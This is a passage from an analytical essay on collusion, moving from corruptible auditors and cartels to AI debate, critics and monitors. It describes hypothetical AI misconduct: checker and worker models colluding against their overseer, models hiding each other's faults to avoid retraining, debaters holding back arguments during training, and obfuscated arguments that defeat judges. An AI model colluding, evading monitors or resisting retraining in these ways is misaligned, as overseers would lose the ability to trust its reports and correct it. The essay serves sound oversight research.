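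The principal may not be able to find an incorruptible auditor. Kofman and Lawarrée's *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* shows how two corruptible auditors can control each other. The council sends two engineers at the same time. If their reports differ, it rewards the one who can prove that the ground is firm and punishes the other. The contractor has at most £100,000 to spend on bribes, or £50,000 for each engineer if he splits it equally. In the table, the reward and the punishment are £60,000 each, and no bribe money is wasted.

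| Ground is firm; gains in £ thousand | Second engineer tells the truth | Second engineer lies |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer tells the truth | 0 for each | First gains 60, second loses 10 |
| First engineer lies | First loses 10, second gains 60 | 50 for each |

Each engineer does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If the other lies, she earns £60,000 by telling the truth and £50,000 by lying. If the other tells the truth, lying costs her £10,000. Both therefore tell the truth, and the council never has to pay the reward. The only extra cost is the second engineer's fee.

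To save on that fee, the council might send the second engineer to check only some of the first engineer's reports of soft ground. With the incorruptible outsider, a larger punishment makes up for less frequent checks, but Kofman and Lawarrée find that it does not when the second engineer can also take a bribe. If each engineer expects the other to be corrupt, neither expects to be exposed, so even an unlimited punishment does not deter them. Honesty can also be an equilibrium if the punishment is large enough, but bribery is more likely because the engineers and the contractor would all be better off with it.

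The council can prevent bribery by telling the second engineer her position only some of the time, without letting the contractor know whether it has told her. Always telling each engineer whether she is first or second does not help, because the contractor can then give the first a token bribe and save most of his money for the second. An engineer who knows that she is second, and finds firm ground, can be sure that the first one lied. She can be sure of the reward, so she will want at least as much for her silence, and the contractor cannot profitably offer that much to someone who may not know her position. If the council sends a second engineer half the time and tells half of those engineers that they are second, the paper's formulas imply that a reward of £90,000 and a punishment equivalent to £220,000 would prevent bribery.

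Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that the method would suit the US tax authority, whose files the law bars outside investigators from seeing. But they warn that the engineers must not be able to communicate, and that working together repeatedly makes them more likely to collude.

The table shows how much repetition matters. Suppose two engineers have each been earning £50,000 per job by lying, and neither would trust the other again after a betrayal. An engineer who tells the truth gains £60,000 once. If she keeps lying, she gets £50,000 now and may get more later. With a one in six chance after each job that the two will work together again, lying is also worth £60,000 on average. Even if the council raised the reward for telling the truth to £100,000, a one in two chance would be enough for lying to match it. *Triggering Inspections* describes the same pattern in price-fixing, where firms that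 would never collude if they dealt only once may do so when they expect to deal again.

### What makes collusion easier, and how to hinder it

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review how human institutions deal with collusion and ask whether the same methods would work on AI systems. They report that collusion is easier when the members of a small group deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the stakes are high, and when newcomers face barriers. The group also needs some way to detect and punish members who break the agreement, and it benefits if regulators, auditors and the press are not watching closely.

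Many professions meet several of these conditions. A region may have only a handful of surgeons who can review a difficult spinal operation. They trained in the same few hospitals, refer patients to each other, and need a licence that keeps outsiders from competing.

Leniency programmes try to make the members of a group distrust each other. The first to confess escapes punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating prices. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about 1.2 billion euros. Others that cooperated later got smaller reductions. If every firm could expect full immunity, firms would have less to fear from joining a cartel.

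Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, argue that paying individuals, including employees, to come forward can deter collusion more effectively than reducing fines. The bribe condition suggests that this works because the firm has to make silence worthwhile for every employee who knows about the cartel and could claim a reward. Aubert and colleagues also discuss possible side effects on how often firms replace staff and how willingly they cooperate with others.

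Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that the same logic applies to auditors who collude with managers, though he admits that he has strong views on the subject and does not claim to be objective. An auditor who confesses may lose her clients and career even if the authorities grant her immunity, so immunity alone may be a weaker incentive for her than for a truck manufacturer.

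Rotation moves inspectors on before they can build a relationship with the people they inspect. Collusion is harder to sustain when the two sides expect to deal with each other only briefly, and a new inspector may expose what her predecessor ignored. But *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* describes how lasting relationships can sustain good work as well as secret payments. An inspector who moves every year may also never learn enough to notice a subtle fault.

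Random assignment goes further, because it prevents the person under inspection from choosing a friendly inspector or paying one in advance. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used it as part of a wider reform. Random assignment works best with a large pool of inspectors, because if there are only three, the contractor can win over all of them.

Newcomers can upset an understanding that suits the existing members. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three operators had avoided offering cheap brands that would draw customers from their own more expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched cheap brands to protect their market share. A principal can similarly invite experts from another region or discipline, if he can find competent ones.

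Limits on communication make it harder to form an agreement and to check that others are keeping it. In an open auction, bidders can watch each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. With sealed bids, a cartel member can secretly undercut the others and win the contract before they find out. A principal can likewise make collusion harder by asking experts for their reports separately and at the same time.

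This conflicts with two recommendations from the theory of rival experts. Krishna and Morgan's minister needs one engineer to answer the other's objection, so the two must hear each other. Gromb and Martimort's principal can publish the reports to prove that he has not cheated, but this also shows each expert whether the others kept to their agreement. One compromise is to collect sealed reports first and allow rebuttals afterwards. The experts would then commit themselves before hearing each other, although over many cases they could still learn who goes along with the group.

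### Loyalty and tacit collusion

In the models, experts take bribes to stay silent, but professionals often protect each other without being paid. A surgeon may not want to ruin a colleague she trained with, or may fear that others will stop referring patients to her if she does. The reward for reporting a fault then has to outweigh her reluctance and any bribe combined. If the council's engineer would give up £30,000 to avoid harming a friend, the reward needed in the first example rises from £80,000 to £110,000, which is more than the council saves. Even if the contractor offers her nothing, she will stay silent if the reward for reporting is below £30,000.

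Loyalty is also harder to prove than bribery. An investigator can look for payments in a bank account, but a lenient review written out of friendship looks much like one written out of honest conviction. Rotating reviewers and assigning them at random can help by making experts less likely to review their friends.

Tacit collusion leaves even less evidence. Two surgeons who return each other's leniency have no agreement to confess, so an offer of immunity may achieve nothing. Changing what they know about each other's reviews may work better. The European Commission took this approach with container shipping companies that had been signalling future price rises through public announcements. It made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, but did not fine them. Hiding reviewers' names could work similarly for surgeons, because none of them would know whose leniency to return.

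Inspectors can also come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. Idowu and colleagues call this "cognitive capture" when it happens to regulators who have long dealt with an industry. An inspector who sincerely adopts the industry's view is making a correlated error rather than colluding, so replacing her may help where a reward would not.

### Why side deals break down

Those who favour setting experts against each other can reply that these models make collusion look too easy. No court will enforce a bribe. If the contractor pays the engineer in advance, she can keep the money and report him anyway. If he promises to pay her afterwards, he can break his promise, and she cannot sue him without incriminating herself.

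The towns in Laffont and Martimort's model avoid this difficulty only because a third party arranges and enforces their agreement. Laffont and Martimort describe this as a shortcut that stands in for repeated dealings, and say it gives an upper limit on what colluding agents can achieve. Real colluders will often achieve less, so a principal who designs his contracts around this limit may pay for more protection than he needs.

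Adding experts also raises the cost of bribing them to stay silent. If any one expert can prove the truth and claim a reward for exposing the others, the contractor must offer each at least as much as the reward. With three engineers and a reward of £40,000, he would need £120,000 to protect a gain of £100,000. The council could reduce the reward further by hiring more engineers, but it would have to pay their fees.

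The truck manufacturers' case shows that one defector can bring down a cartel, but also that years can pass before anyone defects. The members could not enforce their agreement in court, but repeated dealings held them to it, since each had future profits to lose by confessing. The reply is therefore most convincing for experts who are not friends and are unlikely to meet again.

Whether experts collude also depends on what evidence a defector can show. An engineer who defects can bring the council a sample of firm ground, and the council can then reward her and punish the engineer who lied. A surgeon who defects may have only her opinion that a colleague's operation was unnecessary, and the patient cannot easily tell whether she has exposed collusion, honestly disagrees or wants the patient's business.

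## The case for setting AI systems against each other

Supporters of AI debate think that two AI systems can give a layperson better evidence than a surgeon who only gives an opinion of a colleague's work. The rules of a debate can force the systems to break a disagreement into smaller and smaller pieces, until one is simple enough for a layperson to check.

Setting AI systems against each other is meant to address a weakness in how developers train them. People rate a system's answers, and the developer adjusts the system to earn higher ratings. In *Writeup*, an account of work at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers. The more capable an AI system is relative to the people rating it, the more its training resembles the physicist's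 contract. Debate would add a second physicist, paid for exposing the first one's mistakes.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Over many such debates, often between copies of the same model, training gradually makes the debaters better at winning.

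People could not judge that many debates, so a model that has learned to predict their verdicts would judge most of them. Once training ends, the developer can ask questions and use the answers without running a debate.

Unlike courtroom advocates, these debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both to tell the truth, because a debater that lies gives its opponent something to expose. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as an empirical question in any particular setting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments that give the claim some support, in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

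Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now check how long the express service takes instead of weighing the beaches, weather and fares. If the first debater switches from Alaska to Hawaii, it loses, because it has admitted that its original answer was not the best. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to judging a game of Go, where an amateur cannot tell whether a master's move was good but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters.

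Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a dispute narrows. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Say one debater, the proposer, claims there are seven. The rules require it to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and the other debater, the challenger, picks a half with a wrong count for the next round.

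| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

The proposer now has to maintain that 15 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by three. The same method would work for a dispute over the number of primes up to a billion, even if the judge could never count them all, because thirty halvings reduce a billion numbers to one. If the proposer had told the truth at the start, the challenger would not have found a false count in either half.

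In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately be based on something a human fully understood. The developer would then use the models as tools for reaching that understanding, without having to defer to them.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can solve only problems that take polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists treat these problems as manageable and call the class of such questions P. If an adviser can give the judge a solution to check, he can also answer the questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is larger. For example, he may be unable to find the factors of a huge number, but he can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

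The judge can settle harder questions when the AI has an opponent. In a debate of two statements, the proposer wins if it can find a statement that persuades the judge whatever the challenger replies. Each extra exchange adds another layer of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting the primes in an enormous range and finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

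The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. In the prime example, the challenger must know the true count for each half, or it may attack the wrong one. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect practical systems to achieve all of PSPACE. They also list ways real training could fall short. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Or both debaters might learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that if one started lying again, it would win.

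When Barnes and colleagues had people play the game, dishonest debaters often escaped by making an ambiguous claim and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was a form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from the time of the claim, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. A liar then has to commit to every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, this extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to an even larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Human experts can only imitate the procedure, because a person can't be returned to an earlier state of mind.

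### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination did not solve the most serious problem. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say which steps are flawed.

The product of two very large primes is a simple example. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't say which without factoring the number, and much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to do that. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater can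 divide it into ten smaller ranges.

In other subjects, a debater can use a trick from logic to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent that does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, which doubles the number of assertions each round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false, so an opponent that picks one at random will nearly always pick a true one and lose.

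Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust similar arguments. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these did not look different from honest ones. The judge cannot rule against every long argument whose steps nobody has refuted, since honest arguments can be long too. An honest debater has to say that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about an honest argument.

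This greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full. They think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they could produce such a proof for a layperson.

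They think the problem does not affect arguments small enough for a search to find any flaw, or arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. Later theoretical work has developed both exceptions.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops the first exception. The proposer writes out its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge, and the challenger points to a step it says is wrong. Because every step is written out, an honest challenger can work through them and find the error with a polynomial amount of work. It wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. If a model drafted a 500-page contract, a human rater might need to read only a few sentences.

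The 2023 paper also gives a reason to use two rival models instead of one that proves its own answers. Computer scientists have long known how a powerful but untrusted machine can prove results to a much weaker one. Those methods require an exact definition of a correct answer, but some questions, such as whether a contract is fair, depend partly on human judgement, which a developer can discover only by asking people. The main theorems about single provers fail for problems that include such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

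The proposer may be unable to meet their requirement to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge may become far too long for the system to produce in a form that people can judge. A programmer under the same requirement would have to document every line of her code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any objection a reviewer could raise. The requirement also gives up an advantage of the prime-counting debate, in which the proposer never had to list all the numbers.

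### Asking for probabilities

The second exception covers robust arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a different procedure, which doesn't require the challenger to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. A human judges the last claim the debate reaches.

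Suppose that a false answer rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and that one is false but neither model can identify it. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover disputes one of these probabilities as too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 10 points each time, but it will lose 90 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Under the older rules, a challenger guessing at random would have picked a true claim nine times in ten, and the model defending the false answer would have won.

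A dishonest estimator could say exactly the same about ten claims that are all true. The honest prover would then gain only 10 points by exposing a lie about the whole answer. This is why the procedure needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If every supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ is a number that the rules fix in advance. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of ten, so doubts of 10 per cent about each can add up to certainty that it fails. If a drug's reputation rests on a majority vote of many studies, and two thirds of them favour it, ρ is only four.

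If its argument is stable, an honest prover that can answer every claim it relies on wins against any estimator. Even without stability, a dishonest prover loses on average to an estimator that needs only somewhat more computing power. The procedure is therefore cautious, and it will reject some true answers because the prover can support them only with delicate arguments. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, for example, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply proofs in a form that a computer can verify.

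An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Even the corrected theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs one with a method that nobody could run, because each step would require knowing the right answers. This leaves open how to find such an estimator in practice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any investigation into how people can oversee more capable AI systems.

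*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Suppose the right answer to a question is the one that most of 99 papers support, and a proposer claims that 66 of them support its answer. If the answer is wrong, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are lies. A challenger that checks one of the 66 at random has about one chance in four of catching a lie. If the proposer claims that only 50 papers support its answer, a single lie could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, the challenger can instead win by showing that the claim is too sensitive to small errors.

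Debate avoids more checking as it goes deeper. If each paper's reliability depended on another 99 claims, and each of those on 99 more, the lowest level would have nearly a million claims. With a one in four chance of success at each of the three levels, a single debate would catch a liar about one time in 64, and 300 debates would catch it about 99 per cent of the time.

The new procedure also gives a stronger guarantee. In the 2025 version, the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover's, and honesty is rewarded only on average across many questions. Li and colleagues show that under the new procedure honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Delicate arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless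 theorists can assume something more about how people judge.

### What else has to hold

In May 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched a safety case based on prover-estimator debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, the system would do AI research in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then send out a paper. Before anyone used the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker would debate it several times, and the paper would have to pass every time. The developer would then reset the data centre.

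The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game nearly as well as possible.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate does not rise once the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

UK AISI considers the first claim a major gap. A debater might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Developers would need evidence that the debaters are not holding back, and UK AISI says nobody yet knows a robust way to get it.

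The second claim depends on competent judges as well as the theory above. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a bias that judges share. A model that stands in for human judges might also deliberately misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even when a debate establishes the right facts, a debater's framing may steer how the judge interprets them.

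For the third claim, the developer would keep debating the system's answers and retraining it while it works. The fourth depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If the system takes 1,000 actions and 1 per cent are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, too few to sabotage the research if doing so required fifty. UK AISI treats each error as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. The argument fails where one action could do great harm, so the sketch does not cover what UK AISI calls high-stakes uses. UK AISI concludes that nobody could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques, though it thinks the gaps are worth trying to close.

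The sketch appeared before the correction to the stability theorem and Li and colleagues' results. This later work strengthens the second claim for robust arguments. It also weakens UK AISI's hope that future procedures might work without stability, at least for procedures that use human judgement only as a source of answers. It does not strengthen the first claim, which is about what training produces, not what the best debaters would do.

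### Debaters, critics and monitors

AI developers can also have one model check another without a full debate. A critic looks for faults in an answer without having to defend its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies critics as a way to help a weak judge decide how much to reward a stronger model. If the models a developer trusts are not capable enough to understand the work, the developer may resort to untrusted monitoring, in which the checking model may itself be untrustworthy. This check depends on the two models not colluding.

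| | What earns it a reward in training | What it loses by ignoring a fault | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater | Winning the judge's verdict | Possibly the debate | To persuade the judge by any means |
| Critic | Faults that the judge accepts | The reward for that fault | To invent faults |
| Monitor | Accurate warnings | Little, unless someone else finds the fault | To stay silent, if it gains from the other model's success |

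A debater has the strongest reason to expose its opponent. Like the two litigants fighting over a fixed sum, debaters have nothing to gain by agreeing to withhold information. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to resolve their disagreements instead of competing, and that the judge verify what they agree on. This answers a real objection to debate, that a liar can win by being more convincing. But it brings back the weakness of the bank's contract with two loan assessors, who could skip the work and still get paid by submitting matching reports.

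A critic that is rewarded for each reported fault that is accepted is like the engineer paid a bounty for proving that the ground is firm, except that the critic may be able to fake its evidence. One remedy is to have another model criticise the criticism. Li and colleagues report that developers have already used this method in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning.

The monitor is most like the council's lone engineer, because no rival gains by revealing that the monitor kept quiet. Its reward therefore has to make up for anything it might gain from silence. The monitor normally receives that reward only in training. After deployment, the developer relies on the habits the monitor learned in training, unless the developer keeps testing and retraining it, as UK AISI proposes for its researcher.

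Debate is zero-sum only in the debaters' scores. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentioned the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it, and that some later papers study a fictitious game used only for analysis and training. If both debaters wanted something the judge's verdict could help them get, such as more computing power or less supervision, one might do better by losing.

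## The case that capable AI systems will cooperate against their overseer

Two debaters that both want something other than the judge's verdict have a reason to make a deal, but no court would enforce it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research organisation MIRI argues that capable AI systems could cooperate without outside enforcement. He expects any attempt to use them against each other to fail once they can predict, even probabilistically, what each other's code will do.

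In his example, one AI system designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting it.

Yudkowsky expects the same of twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) with twenty different goals. He thinks they would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code and so cannot join the bargain. He is describing a distant level of ability, and he says that human-level intelligences could not verify the designer's commitment.

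### How AI systems could reach a deal

*On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) uses a simple game to separate the ways AI systems could come to cooperate against their overseer. Every day, two AI agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. The table shows what happens when both try to steal.

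| Both agents try to steal | Second agent lets the theft happen | Second agent interferes |
|---|---|---|
| First agent lets the theft happen | Each gains 1 | First loses 2, second gains 2 |
| First agent interferes | First gains 2, second loses 2 | Each loses 1 |

The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by interfering, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither interfered. Christiano calls it extremely brittle reasoning to conclude from this that neither agent will dare to steal.

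If the agents meet every day, each can tolerate the other's thefts as long as the other returns the favour, like the council's engineers who expected to work together again. A developer can disrupt this more easily than a council can, by starting each check with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier checks. But that removes the incentive only if the model has no goals beyond the current check. A model with a lasting goal could still do a favour that helps its other copies later.

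Agents that meet only once can still cooperate if they can read each other's programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium in 2004. Each agent hands in a program to play for it, and the program can read its opponent before acting. In the cookie game, both agents might hand in these instructions:

*If the other program is identical to this one, steal a cookie and let the other agent steal. Otherwise, steal nothing and stop any theft.*

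Each agent then gains 1. An agent that submits any other program faces an opponent that blocks its thefts and attempts none itself, so it can gain nothing. Neither agent has a reason to change its program, and no outsider has to enforce the deal.

This version is fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs different. A more flexible program could cooperate with any opponent it can prove will cooperate in return. But a modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows what goes on inside them. A checker would have to establish from those numbers that the model will reliably cooperate, and the developer would have to give the checker access to them.

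A system might settle for a good guess. If it thinks the other agent will keep its side of the bargain with probability q, it expects to gain

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 = 3q − 2

by stealing and letting the other steal. It has to be more than two-thirds sure of the other agent just to break even. If betrayal cost it 20, perhaps because the developer would delete it, it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure.

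Identical copies can be much surer of what each other will do. If two copies of a model face exactly the same situation and their outputs involve no randomness, they will make the same choice. Only two results in the table are then possible, and both agents gain 1 if they let the thefts happen. Whether a copy acts on this depends on how it makes decisions. If it treats the other copy's choice as already fixed, interfering still looks better. Christiano thinks developers can influence which kind of reasoning a system uses through training.

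Copies also seldom face the same situation, because the developer asks one to do the work and another to check it. *The Symmetry Trap* (2026) finds that identical agents do badly in games where they need to act differently, such as when one has to give way. A plot that needs one copy to act and another to keep watch might run into this problem, unless the developer has given the copies different roles.

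Systems that are not copies might still predict each other. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all superintelligences would arrive at them independently. Each could then use its own reasoning to predict what the others would do. But it would still have to find out what the others want and know, and a developer can give each system different information.

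AI systems can cooperate without striking a bargain if they want the same thing. For example, two models might both want to avoid retraining. If exposing either model's faults would lead the developer to retrain both, each would have a reason to hide the other's. Buying the model that does the checking from another company may provide less variety than it seems to. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, point out that companies often train smaller models to imitate leading ones, that their training texts overlap, and that the people who rate their models' answers apply similar standards.

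### Two sellers who ask the same model

Cao and Hu mainly study how a shared language model can raise prices without any deal between the sellers who use it. In their theoretical model, two competing sellers ask the same language model what to charge and follow its advice. In each round, the language model leans towards either high or low prices. Each seller separately receives a recommendation that matches this lean with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity.

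Suppose each seller earns 3.2 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 3.6 and the other earns 1.6. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns 0.4 more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

If the model leans each way half the time and ρ is 0.9, the two sellers get the same advice in 82 per cent of rounds. The table compares this with the case where their advice is unrelated.

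| Average profit after advice to charge | The high price | The low price |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers use the same model | 2.91 | 2.29 |
| The two sellers' advice is unrelated | 2.40 | 2.80 |

The company that provides the model periodically retrains it on both sellers' results. When both sellers use the same model, high prices appear to have worked better, so retraining makes the model recommend them more often. If the sellers had received unrelated advice, the same retraining would have pushed prices down.

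Output fidelity determines whether high prices can last. The threshold is

ρ = [1 + √((2 − r) / r)] / 2

where r, a number between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are. It is 1.6 in this example, which puts the threshold at 0.75. Below it, the sellers always end up charging low prices. Above it, the result depends on where the model starts. At a fidelity of 0.9, with a large amount of data in each round of retraining, a model that initially leans high more than about 5 per cent of the time ends up doing so about 95 per cent of the time. Each seller then charges the high price in 86 per cent of rounds, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder for a regulator to detect.

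Ordinary business practices push sellers toward high prices. Firms usually want a model to give consistent answers, so they reduce the randomness in its output, which raises its fidelity. Retraining is expensive, so providers do it rarely and on large batches of data, which removes chance fluctuations that might otherwise have returned the sellers to low prices.

The revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (June 2026), emphasises that anything that weakens the link between the model's lean and the sellers' prices favours competition, such as sellers using different providers or sometimes ignoring the advice. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, also find in a theoretical model that consumers do worse when firms' algorithms make more correlated predictions.

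Experiments confirm that language models can keep prices high, though not necessarily by this mechanism. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, partly out of concern about starting price wars.

These results are much weaker evidence about oversight than about pricing. The agents that raise prices are serving their principals, the sellers, at the expense of customers. Neither agent gains anything by exposing the other, whereas a checker would. A developer who trains checkers also chooses what to reward. If he plants faults in the work and rewards each checker for finding them, a checker that stays silent loses its reward even if all the others stay silent too. The pricing result would apply to checkers if he rewarded them for agreeing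 with each other, because they could then all earn rewards by being lenient, just as sellers can all profit by keeping prices high.

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three ways of overseeing pricing agents: logging their prices, asking them to revise their prices, and vetoing their prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three. The experiment did not test whether an AI overseer would side with the agents.

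### Arrangements that make collusion fragile

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the idea that capable systems will inevitably collude. He argues that a developer can get reliable answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them, by arranging them so that collusion is too difficult or too risky. In his account, collusion becomes fragile when:

- many systems would have to take part, and a single defector would ruin the plan;
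- the systems have different histories and opposed tasks, such as proposing a design and attacking it;
- they can exchange information only through a few narrow channels;
- each makes a single decision, without seeing what the others have done;
- they do not share knowledge of the circumstances they are in.

Drexler thinks engineers would want most of this anyway, because several different systems will produce better proposals than one, and varied critics will find more faults. A model that answers each question afresh also gives more stable results than one that changes with experience. He returns to the subject in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he considers what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence.

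Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. The setup in Yudkowsky's staples example breaks several of Drexler's rules. It has only one checker, which can study the designer closely enough to verify a promise and knows enough about the world to value half of it.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, provide some evidence on the number and diversity of agents, again from pricing. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available model, set prices repeatedly without being told how demand worked. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profits over longer or shorter periods.

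| Agents setting prices | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large and one small version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims and information weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect, but a difference in size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This is a problem for developers who hope to check a model with a smaller version of itself. Adding a third agent raised prices, and more agents helped only once there were four or five.

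Yudkowsky would not accept experiments on current models as evidence about superintelligent ones. He argues that many problems, such as systems deliberately looking better behaved than they are, will appear only at dangerous levels of ability. If he is right, Drexler's arrangements could work for years and then fail without warning. But this also makes his prediction hard to test. Christiano complained in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion relied on many unstated assumptions, and that he could assess it only if someone set them out.

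### What opposed rewards leave behind

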